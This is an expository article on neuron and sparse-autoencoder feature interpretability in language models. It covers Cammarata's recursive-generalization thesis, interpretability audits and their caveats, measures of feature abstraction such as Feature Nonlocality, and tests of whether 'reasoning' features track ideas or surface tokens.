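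The students also found an average of 3.6 patterns per key. Some keys mixed levels of abstraction, such as one in layer 6 that matched military texts ending in "base" or "bases". The count does not show whether the patterns that share a neuron are related, which is the subject of the later dispute.

### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the AI start-up Goodfire in October 2026, Nick Cammarata recalls two results from 2023 that made interpreting individual neurons look hopeless. Bricken and colleagues rated the neurons of their one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. At OpenAI, a project that Cammarata had started used language models to describe neurons automatically. By the project's most generous measure, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable.

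The usual explanation was superposition, which would pack unrelated things into the same neuron. Cammarata now thinks that this was mostly wrong and proposes what he calls recursive generalization. A neuron grows offshoots, as a branch does, and each offshoot is close to something that the neuron already covers. His main example has three steps:

1. The neuron detects the letters "iy".
2. It extends to "diy", which contains those letters.
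3. It extends to "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but does not contain "iy".

The first extension is based on spelling and the second on meaning. Someone who saw only the finished neuron would find that it responds to both a string of letters and a phrase that doesn't contain that string, and might conclude that the mixture was arbitrary.

The essay, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, gives other examples at different levels of abstraction. One neuron responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali and to base64-encoded web addresses. The decoded addresses contained words with "pr", and Cammarata traced the Bengali back to "pr" as well. Another neuron responds to the righteousness people feel when a bargain purchase works better than the expensive alternative. No list of words would cover that idea, and Cammarata writes that neurons for such feelings or social cues are among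 the most common he has found.

Cammarata makes the same argument about images. A neuron in an early image model, InceptionV1, became the standard example of polysemanticity because it responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he now describes it as a detector of V-shaped contours. It also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes reduce its activation.

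The rounded shapes are important evidence because they show that the description also predicts what the neuron does *not* respond to. Without such a check, the hypothesis is hard to refute, because an observer looking for a link after the fact can connect almost any two things through a chain of loose associations.

### Ninety per cent of what?

Cammarata and his colleagues also conducted a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. They estimate that about 90% of "neuron poles" each have a single main job, though many of these also respond to a few closely related things. About 7% combine two related jobs, and the other 2–4% remain unclear.

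Neurons have poles in these models because their activations can be negative. The activation is the product of two numbers:

activation = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

The model learns the vectors g (the gate) and u during training. SiLU is a smoother version of ReLU that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. If g·x is 3, SiLU gives 2.86. The activation is then 5.7 if u·x is 2, and −5.7 if u·x is −2. The neuron adds a multiple of its value vector in the first case and subtracts the same multiple in the second. The texts that produce the two cases may have little in common.

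The audit therefore counts a neuron with one job at each pole as two successes, even if the jobs are unrelated. If a neuron's two poles were independent, a rate of 90% per pole would mean that only 81% of neurons had one main job at each.

The result also depends on the minimum activation that counts. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that activates more weakly for voyages in general and steam engines. The threshold can be a fraction of the neuron's highest activation or a percentile, and these can select very different numbers of tokens. If a neuron's highest activation is 10 and only three tokens in a million produce an activation above 5, a threshold of half the maximum leaves three tokens to explain, while the top 1% leaves 10,000.

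Someone also has to decide what counts as one job, for instance whether responding to closely related idioms in two languages does. When Cammarata looked more closely at some sets of neurons and considered only strong activations, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. These samples were small, and this is a different standard from having one job. The "iy" neuron isn't an arbitrary mixture, but many people would say it has more than one meaning.

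Errors can also make neurons look messier than they are. The *Titanic* neuron seemed to have unrelated functions because the researchers' tool used only the preceding text, while the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next. Cammarata treats any single score as a rough indication and says he included one because early readers wanted a number.

Many readers compared the 90% with the 1.7% from 2023, but thezvi warns that the two figures are not directly comparable. The 2023 project studied GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 307,200 neurons. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata has since re-examined a random sample of 500 of those neurons with modern tools.

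| Model | Year of the estimate | Unit | Condition | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 2023 | neuron | interpretable by the project's most generous measure | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2026 | neuron | one main meaning | about 70% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2026 | pole | one main job | about 90% |

The first two rows cover the same model, and the margin of error for a sample of 500 is only about four percentage points, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools, a more lenient condition or both. The rise from 70% to 90% could at most show that newer models have clearer neurons, but the unit changed at the same time.

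### Predicting a neuron from its description

A description of a neuron is more convincing if it predicts what the neuron will do on new text. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested descriptions this way on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which uses only some of its feed-forward neurons for each token. Goodfire published the study, which Cammarata co-authored, in November as a companion to his essay.

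They first tested whether weak activations matter. On each pass through the model, they set the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations to zero, which increased the model's prediction loss by 2.9%. This supports judging neurons mainly by their strong activations, as Cammarata does. It does not show that 92.2% of the neurons are dispensable, because the same neuron can be among the weakest on one token and among the strongest on the next. The loss is also an average, so a small increase could hide serious damage to a particular ability. When Gurnee and colleagues ablated the J-space, for example, two-step reasoning collapsed although most predictions hardly changed.

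Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons drove each of a neuron's activations and which later neurons used it, and grouped activations with similar patterns into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. One exception is a neuron for Colorado with a rare mode for "tornado". The two words share their last three letters, so the second mode might have arisen from spelling, but the shared ending isn't enough to establish that.

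Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a description of each. Tigges and colleagues used the descriptions in three ways:

- **Detection.** A judge model used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text. It was right 95% of the time.
- **Simulation.** A model used the description to estimate the neuron's activation on each token, in passages that activate it strongly. Replacing the neuron with these estimates recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from removing it.
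- **Writing.** A model wrote new text from the description. This text activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The detection test is the easiest because most random text is unrelated to any given neuron. "Ships" would be a poor description of a neuron for the *Titanic*, but it would still distinguish passages about the *Titanic* from random ones. Simulation is harder because it requires predicting how strongly the neuron activates at each token. If a perfect simulation could undo 0.10 of the increase in loss from removing a neuron, simulations based on the descriptions would undo 0.073 on average.

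High scores alone would also not show that neurons are special. Any direction in a model's activations has some texts that score highest on it, and a capable agent might find a plausible description for those too. The scores are evidence that training aligned the model's concepts with its individual neurons only if neurons score higher than random directions, which the study includes as a baseline.

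Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, meaning that they represent more than one thing, but argue that a neuron's important activations serve a small number of functions.

### What a neuron writes

The audits mostly classify neurons by what activates them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead looked at what neurons contribute to the output, using the Jacobian lens to see which words a neuron's value vector promotes.

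Their first example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. It promotes "John" in prompts about John the Ripper, a tool for cracking passwords, and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron seems to mix computer security with scripture when judged by its inputs, but its effect on the output is simple, since it promotes the same name both times. An existing automated description of what activates this neuron does not mention "John".

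A neuron's input and output can thus be at different levels of abstraction. This neuron needs evidence from the context to detect that a John is relevant, but what it adds to the residual stream is close to a single token. One would expect this combination near the end of a network, where features have to lead to a particular next word.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is compatible with much higher estimates of polysemanticity, because a neuron can respond to many kinds of text and still write one concept. It always adds the same vector, and only the strength and sign change. The lens also describes vectors by single tokens, which may make some outputs look simpler than they are.

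Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that these outputs keep roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Facts were less concentrated, and making a model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

A second study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), selected neurons for detecting harmful text. These neurons generally did better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They therefore probably respond to more than a few obvious words. But a neuron that responded to a long list of words and phrases could also beat a keyword search, so the result is only modest evidence that the neurons detect harmfulness itself.

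### Nanda's objections

The essay caused a public argument. Some OpenAI employees called it historic, but many interpretability researchers were less impressed. IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, one of them, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He objected that the essay defines single-meaning neurons too loosely, and said that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

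Cammarata's discussion of thresholds supports the first part of this objection. Cammarata argues that it matters little where one draws the line between one meaning and several, because why things share a neuron matters more. That is reasonable when the aim is to understand a network, since a researcher who knows some of a neuron's meanings can better guess the rest if they are related. But it doesn't justify the 90%, which depends on where the line is. The modes in the companion study are a better answer, because they group activations by the neuron's connections to other neurons rather than by whether the texts seem similar to a reader.

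Nanda's other objection, Hindustan Times reports, is that one may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that one understands all of it. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks, and no description of either neuron would reveal this.

The 2026 studies do not remove that concern. Even on strong activations, the descriptions by Tigges and colleagues leave more than a quarter of the recoverable damage unexplained, and they describe one neuron at a time. The concern also applies to dictionary features, which can combine too, as in Templeton and colleagues' example of New York City.

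### Which levels form first in training

Recursive generalization is a claim about the order in which a model learns, so researchers can look for evidence in models at different stages of training. The Pythia developers published 154 snapshots of each model, from random initial weights to the end of training. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, used 32 of these to follow features in the middle layers of Pythia-160m and Pythia-6.9b.

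They trained a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that works on several sets of activations at once. Training a separate dictionary for each snapshot would be less reliable, as *Learning to Read Out* (2026) explains, because each dictionary numbers its features differently and learns a partly different set. Write x(s) for the activation vector at snapshot s. The crosscoder computes

f = σ(W(1)x(1) + W(2)x(2) + … + b)

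x̂(s) = f₁d₁(s) + f₂d₂(s) + … + c(s)

where σ sets weak values to zero. The feature activations f are shared by all the snapshots, but each feature has a separate direction d(s) for each one. These directions can have any length. If a feature doesn't exist at some snapshot, the sparsity penalty shrinks its direction there to almost nothing, so the length shows how strongly the feature is present.

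Until about step 1,000 of 143,000, hardly any new features formed, although the model's predictions were improving rapidly. Ge and colleagues compared the predictions with the actual frequencies of tokens and pairs of tokens, and found that the model was learning almost exclusively these. After that, features appeared roughly in order of complexity:

| What the feature responds to | When it formed |
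|---|---|
| any token that comes after a particular token | mostly steps 1,000–5,000 |
| a token that has occurred before, which helps to predict that the same token will follow it again | mostly steps 10,000–100,000 |
| the wider context | mostly steps 10,000–100,000 |

Grammatical features also formed in stages. In sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns appeared before features that mark the end of the phrase between subject and verb.

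The overall trend is weaker than in these examples. Ge and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 randomly chosen features, from 1 for a single word or token to 5 for diverse contexts with a common theme. The correlation between a feature's rating and when it was strongest was 0.309, so timing accounts for about 10% of the variation in complexity (0.309² ≈ 0.095).

Features at the lowest level of abstraction may need little training. In the first two layers of Pythia-160m, most features already existed in the untrained model. This fits with early layers having many single-token features, since even random embeddings differ from token to token.

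*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) also compared Pythia snapshots and found a shift from features for particular tokens to features for whole groups of words. One early feature detected the piece "ans", as in "vans". Some later features detected nouns formed from verbs, such as "arrival". The shift continued even after the model's accuracy had stopped improving, so tests of performance alone would not have shown it.

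These results fit Cammarata's hypothesis, but they don't show that any one feature grew from a fragment into an idea. A crosscoder could not easily show this, because it gives each feature one activation per token for all the snapshots. Snapshots differ only in the threshold below which that activation counts as zero, so the order of tokens from strongest to weakest activation stays the same. A neuron that first responded most to "iy" and later to "do it yourself" would show up as two features, with the second forming later.

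Neurons are easier to follow through training because each keeps its place in the network. Cammarata writes that he has watched neurons grow and that the pattern holds everywhere he has looked. His examples show that such growth can happen, but not how common it is. To find out, one could choose neurons at random, record the texts that activate them most at each training snapshot, and count how often a neuron responds to a fragment before it responds to a related idea.

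## Measuring how abstract a feature is

A dictionary can contain tens of thousands of features, too many for people to read examples of each, and a feature's layer is a poor guide to its level of abstraction. Researchers have therefore looked for a number that a computer can calculate for every feature. They have counted the tokens that activate a feature, measured how much of the preceding text its activation depends on, and asked language models to rate how abstract it is.

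### Counting the tokens that activate a feature

A feature that is active on only one token is probably less abstract than one that is active on hundreds. Cho and colleagues' gap ratio and purity use this idea, but look only at the top 20 tokens. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, ranked all tokens by a feature's average activation on them and calculated

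token concentration = total activation on the top 30 tokens / total activation on all tokens

If a feature's activations add up to 500 over a collection of texts, and 400 of that falls on the top 30 tokens, its concentration is 0.8.

Ma and colleagues applied this to features that are more active on written-out reasoning than on other text. They took the top 100 such features for each of 14 combinations of model, layer and text collection. The share of features with a concentration above 0.5 ranged from 30% to 78%. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B, the share was 30% with one collection of reasoning texts and 73% with another. Only 32 features were in the top 100 for both collections, so the difference could come from the features, the texts or both.

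The cut-off at 30 tokens also affects a feature's concentration. A feature for the days of the week would have a concentration close to 1 and a feature for plural nouns would have one close to 0, although the first concerns meaning and the second grammatical form.

Entropy needs no cut-off. It is 0 if all of a feature's activation falls on one token, and it increases as the activation spreads over more tokens. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) calculated entropy for dictionaries trained on Pythia models and on copies of these models with random weights. A standard score for how well automated descriptions fit the features was often similar for the trained and random models, but entropy rose with depth only in the trained models.

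However, entropy was also high in a control experiment that gave every occurrence of a token a new random vector. Features in this experiment could not represent which token the model had read, so their high entropy reflected noise. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that entropy does not directly measure abstractness.

### A model of medical records

The clearest increase in token spread is in FlatASCEND, a small transformer trained on coded medical records, which Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) studied in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*. Each token stands for a whole event, such as a diagnosis of sepsis or a normal sodium level, so word pieces don't complicate the count. The table shows results for outpatient records, which use a vocabulary of 220 tokens. The categories are broad groups such as laboratory tests, medications and diagnoses.

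| | Layer 0 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Features active on only one type of token | 45.7% | 0.5% |
| Average number of token types per feature | 2.9 | 29.9 |
| Features active in only one category | 85.3% | 4.4% |
| Entropy over categories | 0.06 | 0.43 |

The entropy of 0.43 (using natural logarithms) is about what a feature would have if 85% of its activation fell in one category and 15% in another. A typical layer-6 feature therefore covers many events but stays mostly within one category. Some features also combine events in a medically sensible way. One from a dictionary for intensive care records responds to benzodiazepines, opioids and propofol, which doctors use together to sedate patients on ventilators.

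Layer 0 is the input to this model, so features there could hardly have depended on anything but the current token. The result for layer 6 is more informative, but an average of 29.9 token types does not show that the tokens belong together, because a feature that mixed unrelated events would also have a high count. At least one layer-6 feature is narrow, responding almost only to normal sodium levels.

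Individual features are also unreliable here. When Sainsbury and colleagues trained the layer-6 dictionary from three different random starts, only 21% of the features had a close match in every run, compared with 42% at layer 0.

### Feature Nonlocality

Token counts ignore the surrounding text, so they cannot distinguish a token-in-context feature from one that responds to its token everywhere. Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, instead measure how widely the evidence for a feature is spread over the text, which is its context reach. Their measure, Feature Nonlocality, works as follows:

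1. Find a token on which the feature is strongly active, and take the 128 tokens of text that end with it. Let z be the feature's activation there and x(t) the embedding of the token at position t.
2. For each position, calculate the gradient, which describes how a very small change to that embedding would change the activation. Its squared length is the position's influence:

   J(t) = ‖∂z/∂x(t)‖²

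3. Divide each influence by the total, so that the shares add up to 1:

   p(t) = J(t) / (J(1) + J(2) + …)

4. Calculate the entropy of the shares, in bits:

   H = −[p(1) log₂ p(1) + p(2) log₂ p(2) + …]

5. Repeat this for the feature's 32 strongest activations and take the average.

Suppose there are four positions. If one position has all the influence, the entropy is 0 bits. If all four have equal influence, each share is 0.25 and the entropy is 4 × 0.25 × 2 = 2 bits. If the influences are 14, 2, 2 and 2, the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.7 × 0.51 + 3 × 0.1 × 3.32, or about 1.36 bits.

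With 128 positions, the maximum score is 7 bits. A score of H bits corresponds to an even spread over 2ᴴ tokens. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a feature for the name "Robert" scores about 1 bit (two tokens), a feature for relative clauses scores about 3 bits (eight tokens), and a feature for expressions of uncertainty scores about 5 bits (32 tokens).

The score depends on how many tokens affect the feature, not on how far away they are. A feature whose activation depended entirely on one word 100 tokens earlier would score 0, the same as a feature that depended only on the current token. The gradient describes only the effect of very small changes, so it may understate the influence of a word whose removal would greatly change the feature's activation.

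### Stability and depth

If Feature Nonlocality measures a property of the feature, it should not depend much on the texts used to calculate it. Lin and colleagues ranked 2,000 features in each layer three times, by their scores on Wikipedia articles, school maths problems and Python code, then compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. In Gemma 2 2B, the correlations were 0.85–0.92 at layer 5 and 0.71–0.73 at layer 20.

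The rankings were less stable in Llama 3 8B, where the average correlations at three depths were 0.61, 0.40 and 0.44. Some of the instability is measurement noise, since even two halves of the same collection do not give identical rankings. Correcting for this noise raises the correlations to 0.67, 0.53 and 0.56, still well short of 1. The comparison includes only features that are active often enough in all three collections, so it leaves out features for particular subjects, whose scores might depend more on the text.

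Average scores rise over the first half of the network and then level off, around layers 13–16 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B. Lin and colleagues found the same pattern in other models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They also found that the score for the whole residual stream follows roughly the same curve as the scores for single features. A feature's score therefore partly reflects how much context its layer has mixed in, so comparisons are fairest between features in the same layer.

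Image models show a similar trend. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) reports a manual check of 100 features per layer for any that depend on parts of the image away from where they are most active. Few features did before layer 9, but about 14% did at layer 22. One of them, labelled "despair", is active only if an image contains both spilled pills and a frowning face.

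### Agreement with other tests of abstraction

Lin and colleagues compared their scores with two tests adapted from Ma and colleagues. One inserts a feature's usual words into unrelated text to see if they activate it, and the other rewords a text to see if the feature stays active. The researchers used 100 features that are more active on reasoning than on other text, taken from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason step by step.

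Features with a wider context reach were harder to activate by inserting words. The rank correlation between reach and the effect of the inserted words was between −0.39 and −0.46, depending on the layer. Features with a wider reach were also more stable when the text was reworded, with a correlation of 0.27. Both correlations have the expected sign, but reach accounts for only about 21% of the variation in the rankings at most in the first case (0.46² ≈ 0.21) and about 7% in the second.

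The results look stronger when features are compared in pairs. Lin and colleagues paired features that activate easily when words are inserted with features that barely respond. The second feature had the higher score in 73–84% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. But these pairs leave out the features in between, which made up about a third of the 100 features at layer 19. The two groups' average scores at that layer were also close, at 4.38 and 4.68 bits, so a single feature's score is weak evidence of which group it belongs to.

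Feature Nonlocality measures something different from ReasonScore, which rates features by how active they are on a list of typical reasoning words. The correlation between the two scores was −0.21.

### Steering with high-scoring features

Lin and colleagues also tested whether features with a wide context reach are more useful for steering. They amplified the highest-scoring fifth of the dictionary, the lowest-scoring fifth, or a random fifth. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

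| Features amplified | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, maths problems | Gemma 2 9B, exam questions in many subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5 | 44.0 |
| Highest scores | 91.1 | 42.4 |
| Lowest scores | 90.3 | 38.8 |
| Random | 90.1 | 43.7 |

In the DeepSeek model, the high-scoring features raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points, but random features raised it by 3.6. The 90% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.0 to 2.1 points, so choosing features by their score has a small and uncertain advantage. In Gemma, no group improved on the unsteered model, and random features did less harm than high-scoring ones. Steering made little difference in Qwen3 8B. Lin and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept and do not claim that the score reliably predicts which features are useful for steering.

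They also audited features that other researchers had used to make a model safer, and found that most responded to position in the text rather than to harmful content.

### Context reach is not abstraction

Feature Nonlocality is based on the idea that recognising an abstract property usually takes more text than recognising a word. This is often true, but some abstract properties can be recognised from very little text, and some concrete ones require a lot.

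A feature that tracks how many brackets are still open in a piece of code may draw on evidence from the whole program, because every earlier bracket can change the count. If 16 brackets had equal influence, the feature would score 4 bits, more than the feature for relative clauses, even though counting brackets requires no information about what the code does. A similar quantity found in a real model is the character count that Claude keeps to break lines at the right width, which depends on many tokens but not on their meaning.

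Conversely, a feature for democracy could activate on "democracy", "démocratie" and "Demokratie". It would be semantic because it tracks one meaning across different words. But if each word were a single token, the current token could provide all the evidence and the score would be close to 0. If the tokenizer split each word into two tokens, the score could rise to 1 bit without any change in what the feature represents.

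| | Evidence in one or two tokens | Evidence spread over the text |
|---|---|---|
| **Form** | the string "54" | the number of open brackets |
| **Meaning** | democracy, named in several languages | the beauty of a scene that the text describes |

The last example is based on one from Lin and colleagues, who say that two features might both be labelled "beauty" even though one responds only to the word and the other responds to descriptions of beautiful scenes. They found real pairs like this among the automated descriptions for Gemma 2 2B. One feature, for phrases about quality, reliability or suitability, scores 1.50 bits, while another, for phrases about product selection and suitability, scores 4.52 bits. Features with similar directions, by contrast, tend to have similar scores even when their descriptions have little in common.

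The choice of texts can also make a semantic feature look more local than it is. Feature Nonlocality uses a feature's strongest activations, and a feature for a concept may be most active where the text names that concept. The Golden Gate Bridge feature might score low on passages that name the bridge, although it also responds to pictures. A low score therefore shows that a few tokens can be enough to activate a feature, but not that the feature responds only to those tokens.

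### Asking a language model

Researchers can use a language model to judge whether a feature's examples share a meaning, which they can't determine from token counts or gradients. Wang and colleagues did this in their census of high-level features.

The judge in *fmxcoders* (2026) scores each feature from 0 to 1 on how clearly its examples share a concept, and separately on how clearly they share a surface pattern, such as spelling or syntax. A feature counts as semantic if it scores above 0.7 for concept and below 0.3 for surface pattern. Separate scores help with features that have no clear pattern, which score low on both but have no good place on a single scale from "surface" to "semantic". However, the judge is shown at most 80 characters on either side of the token that activates the feature, so it could miss evidence from earlier in the text that Feature Nonlocality would detect.

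Judges also make mistakes. In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography* (2026), GPT-4 sorted features into types such as semantic, syntactic and lexical, and two graduate students checked 500 features per layer. The students disagreed with GPT-4 on 14% of the features overall, and on 11% of those it had called semantic. If a judge finds slightly more semantic features in one dictionary than in another, the difference could come from such errors.

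*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) describes a classifier that needs no judge. It uses the model's weights to find the tokens that a feature promotes, then applies three numerical thresholds to decide whether the feature is semantic. As a check, Llama 3 70B was used as a judge to classify features from their top five tokens, and its labels mostly matched the classifier's. This check included only features that had passed all three thresholds or failed all three, so it did not test borderline cases. Both the classifier and the judge also relied on what a feature promotes, which can be at a different level of abstraction from what activates it, as with Shone and Dunlap's neuron for "John".

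Another option is to record context and meaning separately. In the notation of Boggust and colleagues, a description can combine a symbol, lexeme or field with a condition on the surrounding text. For example, a description of colour words in a political context would include "Green" in "Green Party" but not in "green apple". This distinguishes a feature that needs context from one that covers a wide range of meanings. But a language model writes each description from the ten texts that activate the feature most strongly, so the description can leave out what the feature responds to more weakly.

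## Testing whether a feature tracks an idea or only its usual words

When a language model reasons in writing, it often writes "Wait" just before it reconsiders a step. Suppose researchers find a feature that is active at these points. The feature may represent doubt about the last step, or only the word "Wait". The examples that activate it most strongly can't show which, because the doubt and the word nearly always occur together in them.

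Lin and colleagues point out that successful steering also doesn't show whether a feature represents doubt or only makes the token "Wait" more likely. If the feature represents doubt, strengthening it should lead the model to write "Wait" and try something else. If it only makes the token more likely, the model still writes "Wait" and then continues from there. Because a correction is likely to follow that word, the model tries something else in this case too. Ma and colleagues add that simple changes to a model's choice of tokens and the length of its answers can substantially raise its scores on reasoning tests. A better score after steering therefore wouldn't show which kind of feature it was either.

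Ma and colleagues developed a series of tests that change the text instead of the model.

### Choosing candidates by contrast

They define a genuine reasoning feature as one that is much more active on reasoning than on other text, stays inactive on non-reasoning text that contains phrases typical of reasoning, and stays active when someone rewords the reasoning.

To find candidates, they used the first requirement, as many earlier studies had done. They took 1,000 texts with written-out reasoning and 1,000 from a general collection of web text, and cut them to 64 tokens. For each text, they recorded the feature's highest activation at any token. They then compared the two groups using Cohen's d:

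d = (average on reasoning − average on other text) / pooled standard deviation

If the averages are 6 and 2 and the standard deviation is 5, d is 0.8. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The 100 features with the highest d became the candidates. Their average d ranged from 0.68 to 1.04 across the main experiments, so they clearly distinguish the two groups of texts.

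But the reasoning texts also differ from the other group in subject, format and stock phrases, and a feature for any of these could have a high d. Recording only the highest activation makes this problem worse, because a strong response to a single word can give the whole text a high value.

### Adding a few words to ordinary text

To test the second requirement, Ma and colleagues ranked tokens by each candidate feature's average activation on them and inserted three of the top ten into ordinary text. They put the tokens at the start, spread them through the text, or replaced random words with them. In other versions, they inserted short sequences of tokens or included the words that usually come before the token. For each of the eight versions, they calculated d between 500 altered and 500 unaltered texts, then classified the feature by its largest value.

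They call a feature token-driven if d is at least 0.8, partially token-driven if it is from 0.5 up to 0.8, weakly token-driven if it is from 0.2 up to 0.5, and context-dependent if it is below 0.2. The table shows the percentage of candidates that responded, with ranges across layers and collections of reasoning texts.

| Model | Large effect (d at least 0.8) | Any effect (d at least 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
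| Gemma 3 12B | 23–54 | 45–83 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 39–66 | 72–90 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 25–46 | 59–77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26–37 | 67–83 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6–8 | 43–46 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1–2 | 43–56 |

Ma and colleagues summarise their 22 configurations by saying that 45–90% of the candidates activate after the insertion. That range comes from the 14 main configurations, shown in the first three rows. The other rows cover six more. For the remaining two configurations, the researchers ranked the candidates in one layer of Gemma 3 4B by other measures, and 95% and 96% activated.

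"Activate" overstates the smallest of these effects. If activations followed a bell curve, a d of 0.2 would mean that a random altered text had a higher activation than a random unaltered one 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A d of 0.8 would raise that to 71%. In the Gemma 2 models, about half of the candidates responded, but few did so strongly.

In the configuration with the 45% figure, Ma and colleagues also compared how strongly the candidate features activated. The average activation was 417 on ordinary text, 550 after the words were inserted and 558 on reasoning, so the insertion closed 94% of the gap between ordinary text and reasoning. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so by that measure it closed only 36% of the gap. A few very active features probably account for much of the average.

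The experiment also lacks a comparison with random inserted words. In the same configuration, putting the tokens at the very start of the text was most effective for about 70% of the features. Any three stray words there make the text odd, and that oddness could cause some of the rise in activation.

### Counterexamples and paraphrases

Features that hardly responded to inserted words might still detect a longer phrase or a style of writing. Ma and colleagues therefore had a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, look for counterexamples to up to 20 of these features per configuration:

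1. Gemini receives the feature's top tokens and some reasoning texts that strongly activate it, and proposes what the feature detects.
2. It writes texts that fit this description but contain no reasoning. A text counts as a counterexample if it activates the feature more than half as strongly as the best of the original reasoning texts.
3. It rewords the original reasoning texts, keeping the meaning but changing the vocabulary, sentence structure or style. A paraphrase counts if the activation falls below a twentieth of the original maximum.
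4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, with five new texts of each kind per round, until it has three successes of each kind or has completed ten rounds. It then decides what the feature represents.

If the original maximum is 40, a text without reasoning has to reach more than 20, and a paraphrase has to stay below 2.

None of the 248 features tested in the main configurations or the 126 tested in the other eight met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Counterexamples were usually easy to find. Of the 153 features for which Ma and colleagues report the number of rounds, 75% needed at most two rounds, so for those features at least three in ten attempts at each kind of counterexample succeeded.

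Feature 13167 in Gemma 3 4B turned out to detect the opening "First, I need to". It was active on texts about coring an apple and catching one's breath after running to the office. Feature 14872 was active on a first-person account of sharing 17 candies between two children, but not on an impersonal account of the same division.

Some published counterexamples are less convincing. In one for feature 14872, the writer works out which board of a bookshelf goes at the bottom by looking for pre-drilled holes. This is a small piece of reasoning, so a genuine reasoning feature should respond to it. Some paraphrases keep the conclusion but drop the reasoning. One text that activates feature 491 considers where ethical problems with AI might arise. Its paraphrase only states that the risks are greatest when collecting data, so a feature for deliberation should be inactive on it.

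Ma and colleagues also did not test the procedure on a positive control, a feature already known to track a meaning, so it is unclear whether such a feature would pass. The result of zero out of 248 is good evidence that most of the candidates depend on phrasing, but weaker evidence that all of them do.

### Why sparsity can keep the cue and lose the rest

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect features for cues. In their simplified model, the activation on a piece of reasoning is

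h = a v + b g

Here v is the direction of a stable cue, such as the word "wait", which is always present at strength a. The term b g represents everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, such as phrasing and the division into steps. It is spread randomly over n other directions, and its average squared length, or energy, is b².

Suppose that the dictionary already contains one feature for each of these directions, all at right angles. The best activations under the sparsity penalty can then be found separately for each feature. If h has a component x in some direction, the activation z should minimise

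(x − z)² + λ|z|

The solution moves x towards zero by λ/2, or sets it to exactly zero if x was smaller than that. The penalty takes the same amount off every component, which matters little for one large component but can reduce many small ones to zero.

Suppose each component shrinks by λ/2 = 0.1, and the cue and the varied part each have length 1. The cue lies along one direction, so it shrinks from 1 to 0.9 and keeps 0.9² = 81% of its energy. If the varied part is spread evenly over four directions, each component shrinks from 0.5 to 0.4, which leaves 64% of the energy. If it is spread evenly over 100 directions, each component shrinks from 0.1 to 0, and none of the energy remains.

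With random components, some exceed the threshold by chance. Ma and colleagues proved an upper limit on the share of the varied part's energy that survives on average:

share ≤ √(2/π) × e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√n / (2b)

The number u is the threshold divided by the typical size of one component. For a penalty ratio λ/b of 0.2 and 100 directions, u is 0.2 × 10/2 = 1, and the limit is 0.80 × 0.61 = 0.48. With 900 directions, u is 3 and the limit is 0.80 × 0.011/3 = 0.003. A formula in the proof gives the exact shares, which are lower than these limits.

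| Directions in the varied part | Upper limit | Exact share |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 48% | 15% |
| 900 | 0.3% | 0.04% |

Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK autoencoders. If the number of active features is fixed, the share of the varied part that the autoencoder can recover approaches zero as the number of directions grows.

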